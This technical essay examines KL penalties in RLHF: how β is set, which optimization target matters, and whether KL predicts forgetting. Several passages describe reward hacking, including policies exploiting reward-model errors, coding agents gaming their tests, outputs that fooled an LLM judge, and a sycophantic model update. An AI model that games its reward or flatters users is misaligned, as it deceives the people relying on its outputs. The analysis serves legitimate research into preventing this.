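Two implementations with the same KL coefficient can pull the policy toward the reference by different amounts. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) compares the pull on a sampled response, which is $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ for the true KL penalty and $1 - \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi$ for the usual GRPO implementation. The two are nearly equal when the policy and the reference give the response similar probabilities. But if the policy has made the response 10,000 times more likely, the first is about 9.2 and the second is just under 1.

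If the GRPO version of the penalty is applied to whole responses in the three-response example at β = 0.06, training converges to a policy that gives the exploit 86% of the time, compared with 2.6% under the true penalty. In practice, GRPO applies the term to each token. A change spread evenly over a long response leaves each token's ratio near 1, where the approximation is good, so the difference should usually be smaller. It could still be large if an exploit depends on a few very unlikely tokens.

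### Setting β in practice

In early RLHF work, Ziegler and colleagues chose a target KL divergence and adjusted β throughout training to stay near it. Lambert's *Lecture 10* explains that each update raised β by up to 2% if the divergence was above the target and lowered it by up to 2% if it was below. This made runs with different random seeds comparable, since they all ended up at about the same distance from the reference. The method doesn't determine which target to choose. In the three-response example, the best target is a KL divergence of about 2, but we can't find that from the estimated reward.

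Developers later moved to a small fixed β, such as the 0.05 used in Open-instruct, an open training codebase. Researchers who tune β usually train a model at each of several values and compare the results. For summarization, Ackermann and colleagues searched from 0.03 to 0.08 for Pythia 1B without resets and from 0.2 to 0.4 with resets.

The comparison needs a judge other than the reward model used in training, often a stronger model. One method, which Anthropic used in 2022, splits the preference data in half and trains a separate reward model on each half. The policy trains against one reward model, and both score it. When the two scores diverge, the policy has begun to exploit errors in the reward model it trains against. This check can't catch errors that both models share, such as scoring flattery too highly because their training data came from the same group of people.

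Tuning β against a held-out judge finds the value that scores best on whatever the judge measures, and even stronger checks can miss problems. Lambert, in *Lecture 9*, recounts how OpenAI released a GPT-4o update in April 2025 that agreed with almost anything users said, and withdrew it three days later. Training had included a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update did well on offline evaluations, and users in live tests preferred it. Some expert testers said it felt off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy before deployment.

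Many developers have dropped the KL term for tasks where a program can check answers. According to Lambert, GLM-5's developers removed it to speed up improvement. The developers of TMax, a recipe for training agents that work in a terminal, found that a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered reward, and they settled on β = 0. Lambert lists Kimi K2 among models trained without a penalty, but Ackermann and colleagues say that its developers kept one for stability.

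The uniform-error argument may explain why this can work. If a checker is almost never wrong, $e$ is close to zero, and there is almost no error for a penalty to guard against. Ackermann and colleagues tested this directly on grade-school math problems. They trained the same models with a rule that compared the final answer with the correct one, and then with a small language model as the judge. The table shows the percentage of test problems the models answered correctly.

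| Source of reward | Model | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 0.5B | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 |
| Rule | 1.5B | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 |
| Judge | 0.5B | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 |
| Judge | 1.5B | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 |

With the rule, the penalty hurt the smaller model and made little difference to the larger one. With the judge, removing the penalty left the larger model far worse than before training. The judge had access to the correct answers, but training without the penalty still produced outputs that fooled it, and the smaller model's outputs contained superfluous brackets and invented HTML tags. The researchers didn't tune β for these runs, so a better value might have narrowed the gap in the first row.

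A checkable reward can still be wrong. For example, coding agents can exploit the tests that grade them. This makes the reward more wrong for some outputs than others, and a KL penalty is useful against this kind of error.

Developers who drop the reference penalty often still limit how far the policy can move from the copy of the model that generates responses. Agents now take many turns per task, and that copy can drift from the one being trained. Lambert describes several 2026 methods that ignore tokens on which the two copies disagree too much. This kind of limit stabilizes each update but doesn't cap the policy's total distance from the reference over many updates. In *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, He, Qu and colleagues treat the two distances as competing constraints and balance them in a single objective, which they report works better than standard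 RLHF.

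## Which target should people who align models care about?

A developer who tunes β against a held-out judge is optimizing whatever the judge measures, with no KL penalty subtracted. A theorist who bounds the regularized gap is instead targeting the regularized objective, which subtracts the penalty. Other people care only about the response that a reward model ranks highest. Some prefer not to choose a target and report true reward at every distance from the reference policy.

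### The regularized objective as the goal

Xiong and colleagues adopted the regularized objective because reward alone leaves out diversity and fidelity to the original model. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) had already given this position a more formal basis in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. They argue that even if a reward captured human preferences perfectly, a policy that maximized it would put all its probability on the best text, and nobody wants a language model that produces only that text. A more accurate reward model can't prevent this collapse, because the collapsed policy is the correct solution to maximizing the reward.

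They propose treating alignment as Bayesian inference. The reference policy is the prior, the factor $e^{r^*/\beta}$ is the evidence that a response is good, and the regularized optimum is the posterior. In the two-response example at β = 1, the prior odds are even, the evidence favors the better response by a factor of 2.72, and the posterior probability is 73%. As Liu puts it, a regularized gap of ε means learning the posterior to a KL accuracy of ε/β.

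This view separates choosing a target distribution from approximating it. If a chatbot must never curse, for example, one can multiply the prior (the reference policy) by 0 for texts that contain a curse and by 1 for all others, then rescale. The remaining texts keep their relative probabilities, and if 1% of the reference policy's responses contained curses, the new policy has a KL divergence of only 0.01 from it. Korbak and colleagues also argue that the divergence matters more than the reward maximization. Maximizing reward without it degrades the text, while a method that isn't reinforcement learning, and minimizes a different divergence from a target distribution, gets comparable results.

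One objection to the regularized target is that it depends on β and the reference policy, both of which the developer picks. At β = 1 the ideal policy gives the worse response 27% of the time, and at β = 0.1 it almost never does. In ordinary Bayesian inference, the strength of the evidence comes from a model of how the data arose, but here the developer sets it by hand. Korbak and colleagues admit that their view offers little guidance on such settings. *Beyond RLHF* (2025) objects that the objective has no known justification in learning theory, and that the regularization either goes to zero, which makes the ideal model deterministic, or hinders learning. The paper instead assumes that a target language model exists and describes how people's preferences reveal it.

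Defenders of the regularized objective can reply that its optimum doesn't always depend on β. The chatbot that never curses is the same for every β, since its reward is either zero or minus infinity. The choice β = 1 also has a natural meaning when two responses are equally likely under the reference policy, because the regularized optimum then gives each one exactly as often as people prefer it. One could defend matching a 73 to 27 split if it comes from differing tastes, but there is no reason to give the wrong answer 27% of the time just because 27% of people got a hard question wrong.

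So the reply works when someone can say what distribution they want and why. But a β that a developer chose to keep training stable doesn't define good behavior. Developers also may not reach the posterior. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) points out that stopping early also limits the divergence, and doubts that the formal Bayesian result holds for this implicit regularization.

### True reward as the goal

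Huang and colleagues measure true reward against any comparator and value the penalty only as protection against error. The best argument for this is that users receive a model's answers, and the model's distance from an earlier checkpoint doesn't matter to them. At β = 1, the regularized objective ranks a policy that is wrong half the time above one that is always right, and few users would agree with that ranking. True reward also stays the same when a developer changes β or replaces KL with another penalty, so researchers can use it to compare methods with different penalties.

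But the "true" reward in these theorems is a summary of what people want. Korbak and colleagues conclude from agreement rates in three RLHF papers that the idea of a ground-truth reward is problematic. Annotators agreed with one another 68% of the time in the first paper and 72% in the second, and they agreed with the researchers 77% of the time in the first and 63% in the third.

An agreement rate of 68% could arise in two ways. Everyone may have the same preference and report it correctly 80% of the time, so that two people agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Or 80% of people may always prefer response A and 20% always prefer B. If each person makes one comparison, the data look identical in both cases, and the Bradley–Terry fit is a reward difference of log 4 ≈ 1.39. A policy that maximizes this reward always gives A, which is right for everyone in the first case but never gives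 the minority their preferred response in the second.

One reply is to add whatever is missing to the reward. This works for Xiong and colleagues' example of a model that maximizes a safety reward by refusing to answer, because a reward that also counts helpfulness penalizes refusals. But it doesn't work for variety, because $J$ averages the rewards of single responses, and a reward computed on one response can't measure how much it differs from the others.

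How much variety is worth depends on how many responses each person sees. Suppose the 80/20 split reflects real tastes, the model can't tell who is asking, and it gives A with probability $p$. With one response per person, always giving A satisfies 80% of people, while matching the split satisfies only 68%. With two independent responses, always giving A still satisfies 80%, but matching the split gives 84% of people their favorite at least once, and no other $p$ does better. For $k$ independent responses and a share $q$ of people who prefer A, the chance of seeing one's favorite is

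$$q\,\big(1-(1-p)^k\big) + (1-q)\,\big(1-p^k\big),$$

and setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^{1/(k-1)}.$$

That is the optimum of the regularized objective when the reference policy is uniform and β = $k-1$. The result holds only for two possible responses, but it shows how the size of the penalty can depend on how people use the model. With one response per person, the right β is zero and the target is the true reward.

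### Only the best response

Kang defends a still narrower target. Let $y^*(x)$ be the response with the highest true reward and $\hat y(x)$ the one with the highest fitted reward, among those the reference policy can give. Kang's temperature-zero regret is

$$\mathcal{G}(\hat r) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[r^*(x,y^*(x)) - r^*(x,\hat y(x))\big].$$

The argument for the true reward is that many applications use a reward model only to rank or select responses, so errors in the probabilities of the responses not selected do no harm. Even Korbak and colleagues concede that there is a case for caring about the single best output in tasks like translation and summarization.

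Kang's theorems require three assumptions. First, the family of candidate rewards contains the true one. Second, the family is compact, so finitely many small neighborhoods cover it, and each reward varies continuously with the response. Third, for every reward in the family and almost every prompt, the best response has a higher reward than the second best by at least a uniform margin Δ.

With a margin of Δ, two rewards that differ by less than Δ/2 on every response have the same best response, since such a change can't close a gap of Δ. Finitely many neighborhoods of such rewards therefore produce finitely many rules for picking a response, so the regret is either exactly zero or above some positive minimum. Any reward with regret above that minimum must predict people's choices worse than the true reward does, by at least some γ > 0 in expected log loss. The probability that $n$ comparisons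 fail to reveal a difference of that size falls exponentially in $n$.

For offline learning from pairs of the reference policy's responses, the result is

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{G}(\hat r)] \le 2DN e^{-cn}, \qquad c = \frac{\gamma^2}{128\,(\log 2 + 2B)^2}.$$

Here $D$ is the largest possible loss on one prompt, $N$ is the number of neighborhoods of radius γ/32 needed to cover the family, and $B$ bounds the rewards after one subtracts each prompt's average. The number of comparisons needed for a regret of ε grows only as $\log(1/\epsilon)$, compared with $1/\epsilon$ for the regularized gap.

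Online, a greedy learner that refits its reward after every comparison has a total regret below

$$D\left(1 + \left\lceil\frac{\log(2N)}{c}\right\rceil + \frac{1}{e^{c}-1}\right)$$

for any number of rounds, whereas the bounds on total regularized regret grow logarithmically. The online version replaces γ by $\gamma e^{-4B/\beta}$, because the policy that collects the data may rarely give some of the reference policy's responses.

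These rates don't contradict the earlier argument that some problem always leaves a reward gap of order $1/\sqrt n$. That argument relies on problems where the reward difference between two responses shrinks as the data grow, and the margin condition excludes them. Identifying the better response with 95% confidence takes about 150 direct comparisons when the rewards differ by 0.27 and about 108,000 when they differ by 0.01, although in the second case a wrong choice lowers the reward by only 0.01.

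The constants are large. With γ = 0.01, $B = D = 1$ and $N = 1{,}000$, the offline bound requires 113 million comparisons for a regret of 0.01, and only 19% more for a regret of 0.001. In the online setting, the factor in γ increases $1/c$ by a factor of $e^{80}$ at β = 0.1, so a finite bound can still be extremely large.

Kang's simulations reached low regret much sooner. They used six responses, a uniform reference policy, and a reward with 25 unknown weights. Online, with β at 1, 1/2 and 1/3, regret per round fell to nearly zero well before round 100, so cumulative regret leveled off. Offline, Kang averaged regret over 200 runs and fitted two decay curves to the results for 100 to 1,000 comparisons. Exponential decay explained 87.5% of the variance in log regret, while $1/n$ decay explained 65.6%.

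Kang chose the problem to have a margin, though. He drew random problems until the best response led by at least 0.2 on all 20,000 prompts, which took 47 draws. As Kang acknowledges, the fitted family still doesn't satisfy the margin assumption, because it includes a reward function that is zero everywhere.

### The margin assumption and language models

The uniform margin is a strong assumption because it forces rewards that are close together to agree on the best response. If small steps within the family connect any reward to any other, all the rewards must agree, and there is nothing left to learn. This happens with linear rewards whose weights fill a ball, and with neural networks of a fixed shape whose weights vary over a continuous range. The theorems are therefore nontrivial only for families that split into separate pieces, such as a finite list of candidates.

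The exponential offline rate holds even if only the true reward has a margin. A fitted reward within Δ/2 of the true reward still picks the best response, and compactness ensures that every reward with positive regret predicts people's choices worse than the true reward does, by at least some fixed amount. The rest of the proof still holds, with constants that depend on the true reward. This version fits Kang's simulation, where only the true reward has a margin.

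It also allows exact ties, as long as a gap separates the tied responses from all the others. Language tasks have many such ties. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) introduces ModeBench, a benchmark of problems with several correct solutions. Its Python problems have several hundred correct solutions on average. A checker gives all of them the same reward, so there is no unique best response, and picking any correct one loses no reward.

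Open-ended writing fits the margin assumption less well. Changing one word of an excellent essay usually leaves it about as good, so the margin is tiny and the exponential phase starts very late. Kang argues that a margin is natural because people can't reliably distinguish nearly equal responses. That seems like a better reason to ignore small differences than to assume they don't exist.

Rare responses are a more serious problem. Suppose the family includes a reward that overrates the earlier exploit, which has a reference probability of 0.0001, by 1. Only about one comparison in 5,000 includes the exploit, so the mistaken reward's log loss is just 0.000025 higher than the true reward's. Kang's bound would then require over a trillion comparisons for a regret of 0.01. A direct calculation suggests about 200,000 would be enough, but until the exploit has appeared a few dozen times, a selector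 that searches all possible responses may well pick it.

One objection to temperature-zero regret is that deployed models usually sample. In the two-response example at β = 1, a perfect reward model has zero temperature-zero regret, yet the policy trained on it gives the worse response 27% of the time. Lowering the sampling temperature doesn't always fix this, because the policy's most likely response may not have the highest reward. Suppose the better of two responses has a reference probability of 1% and a reward 0.46 higher. At β = 0.2 the trained policy gives it 9% of the time, so always taking the most likely response gives the worse one. Kang's result applies to systems that use the reward model itself to choose the output.

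### True reward at each KL budget

The remaining option is to publish a curve of true reward against KL divergence and let users decide how far from the reference policy they are willing to go. Lambert describes KL as the optimization distance a run has used, so it is natural to ask how much true reward the run gained over that distance. Both measures of suboptimality rank policies at the same divergence in the same order. They can differ only when comparing policies at different divergences, and the curve leaves that comparison to users.

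The ideal curve of reward against divergence also gives the regularized optimum for every β. As β falls, the optimum's divergence grows $1/\beta$ times as fast as its reward, so the slope of the curve is β. Someone who counts each unit of divergence as a loss of 0.1 in reward should stop where the slope has fallen to 0.1.

But few people know how much a unit of KL matters to them. Suppose a reference policy begins half its answers with "Sure" and, independently, gets half its facts wrong. Changing it to always begin with "Sure" produces a KL divergence of 0.69 nats, and so does changing it to always get its facts wrong. A KL budget is useful only if divergence tracks something people care about, and they usually suggest the abilities the model had before RLHF.

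### Is KL a good stand-in for retained abilities?

The best evidence that divergence from the original model matters comes from *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025). They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, by reinforcement learning and by supervised fine-tuning, with dozens of settings for each. Then they tested it on unrelated benchmarks. Divergence on the new task explained 71% of the variance in forgetting, whichever training method they used. It explained 96% in a small image-classification problem, where they could also compute the labels that solve the task with the least divergence. Supervised training on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did.

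They use $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\hat\pi)$, which runs in the opposite direction from the RLHF penalty. It averages over the reference policy's responses and becomes infinite if the trained model drops any of them. The RLHF penalty is only 0.105 when the trained model completely drops a kind of response that made up 10% of the reference policy's output. The trained model can therefore lose an ability that the reference policy used only occasionally while the penalty stays low.

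The direction of the divergence alone doesn't determine how much a method forgets, though. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) finds that reinforcement learning forgets less than supervised fine-tuning in language models. The direction might suggest the opposite, since supervised fine-tuning minimizes a divergence that favors covering every kind of response in its data, while reinforcement learning tends to concentrate on a few. In the paper's simplified model, supervised training can forget less when the original policy has a single peak, but reinforcement learning is more robust to forgetting when there are several.

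Results from 2026 are less favorable to KL as a predictor of forgetting. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) tested the relationship between KL divergence and forgetting on two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. Higher divergence was correlated with more forgetting on one dataset, but the correlation was often negative on another, although each correlation was computed from only six runs. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) compared a supervised model with a version they trained further by reinforcement learning. The further-trained version kept more of its earlier abilities despite diverging more from the base model. They tested only one 3-billion-parameter model, but Shenfeld and colleagues used a model of the same size and family, and both studies included science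 questions.

The most damaging evidence concerns which prompts the divergence is measured on. Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CFA*, trained vision-language models on one narrow task at a time and tested them on ten other benchmarks. The average score barely changed, but individual abilities collapsed. One model reached 99.8% accuracy on medical questions while its score for counting objects fell by 67%. With a KL penalty on the training prompts, the worst drop on any benchmark was still 36% in the main experiments and 53% on another model. They used small penalties (β at most 0.01), so a stronger one might have prevented more of the loss.

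A penalty computed on training prompts can't measure how the model behaves on other prompts. Kumar and colleagues instead kept the model's predictions close to the original's on sequences of random tokens, using a distance based on the meanings of the predicted tokens. With this method, the worst drop ranged from 0.1% to 9.1% across three tasks and three model sizes.

A KL penalty can still help reduce forgetting. In *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), a KL penalty combined with replay of general training data almost eliminated forgetting, though the model learned the new task slightly less well. But the penalty's value may not show how much the model forgot. A curve of reward against KL therefore needs scores on other abilities next to it, including the worst score, because an average can hide a collapse in one ability.

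### Choosing a target by purpose

Much of the disagreement goes away if we ask whether people would still want the KL penalty with a perfect reward model. If they wouldn't, the penalty is there because they doubt the reward, and true reward is the right measure of the result. If they would, the penalty protects something they value, such as variety or an ability the reward leaves out. The target should then include what they value, preferably as a separate measurement, or else as a penalty whose size can be justified.

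For a chat assistant, the penalty serves both purposes. It guards against a reward model that overrates flattery, and people who didn't supply the training labels can check whether it succeeded by judging the trained model's answers. It also preserves abilities that the preference data never tested, which benchmarks can measure. Variety is harder to judge. Losing it doesn't hurt a person who reads only one answer, but it does hurt someone who asks for five story ideas, or a teacher who reads thirty essays written with the same assistant. Since assistants usually sample, Kang's measure doesn't describe what their users get.

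A coding agent trained with checkable rewards has less need for the KL penalty. Lambert considers such rewards much less prone to overoptimization than reward models, and several developers have dropped the penalty. Where the tests are reliable, the target is the share of tasks the agent solves. Whether variety in its solutions matters depends on whether someone runs the agent once or many times. d'Aliberti and colleagues measure variety as the chance that two correct answers to the same problem use different solutions. For a 3-billion-parameter model, training with checkable rewards lowered this figure in 14 of 15 comparisons. The model could solve 73 of 128 Python problems in more than one way before training, and as few as 22 afterwards.

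Larger models are often both accurate and repetitive. GPT-5.6 Sol colored 128 graphs correctly in all 1,024 attempts, but eight attempts at the same graph produced only 1.16 different colorings on average.

In theory, any positive β prevents this collapse, because the regularized optimum keeps the reference policy's proportions among equally good answers. But when β is small, collapsing lowers the regularized objective only slightly. If six correct answers are equally common under the reference policy and training leaves only one, the objective falls by $\beta\log 6$, or 0.018 at β = 0.01.

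*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that a KL penalty, which a larger β strengthens, preserves diversity when the base model is already capable but lowers training accuracy. Researchers also disagree about what causes the collapse. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to the objective. D'Aliberti and colleagues prove that equal rewards favor no solution, and attribute the collapse to the training dynamics, in which an answer with a small early lead gets sampled and reinforced more often. Their remedy stores one example of each correct solution the model finds and trains on all of them equally. It improved accuracy and variety at three model sizes, without a penalty for distance from the reference policy.

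For a best-of-N selector, the target is the true reward of the response it picks from its N draws. Kang's measure comes closest to this but assumes a search over every possible response. A response with a probability of 1% appears in only 15% of batches of 16, so the selector can't pick it in the other 85%, even if the reward model ranks it first. A fairer comparison is with the response in the same batch that has the highest true reward.

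Here N controls how far the output distribution can move from the sampling policy, as β does in KL-regularized RLHF. Selection can make a response at most N times more likely, so the divergence from the sampling policy is at most log N. An exploit with a probability of 0.0001 is selected at most 0.16% of the time when N is 16, but 63% of the time when N is 10,000 and the reward model ranks it first. The developer should therefore check the true reward of the selected responses as N grows, and stop increasing N when that reward starts to fall.
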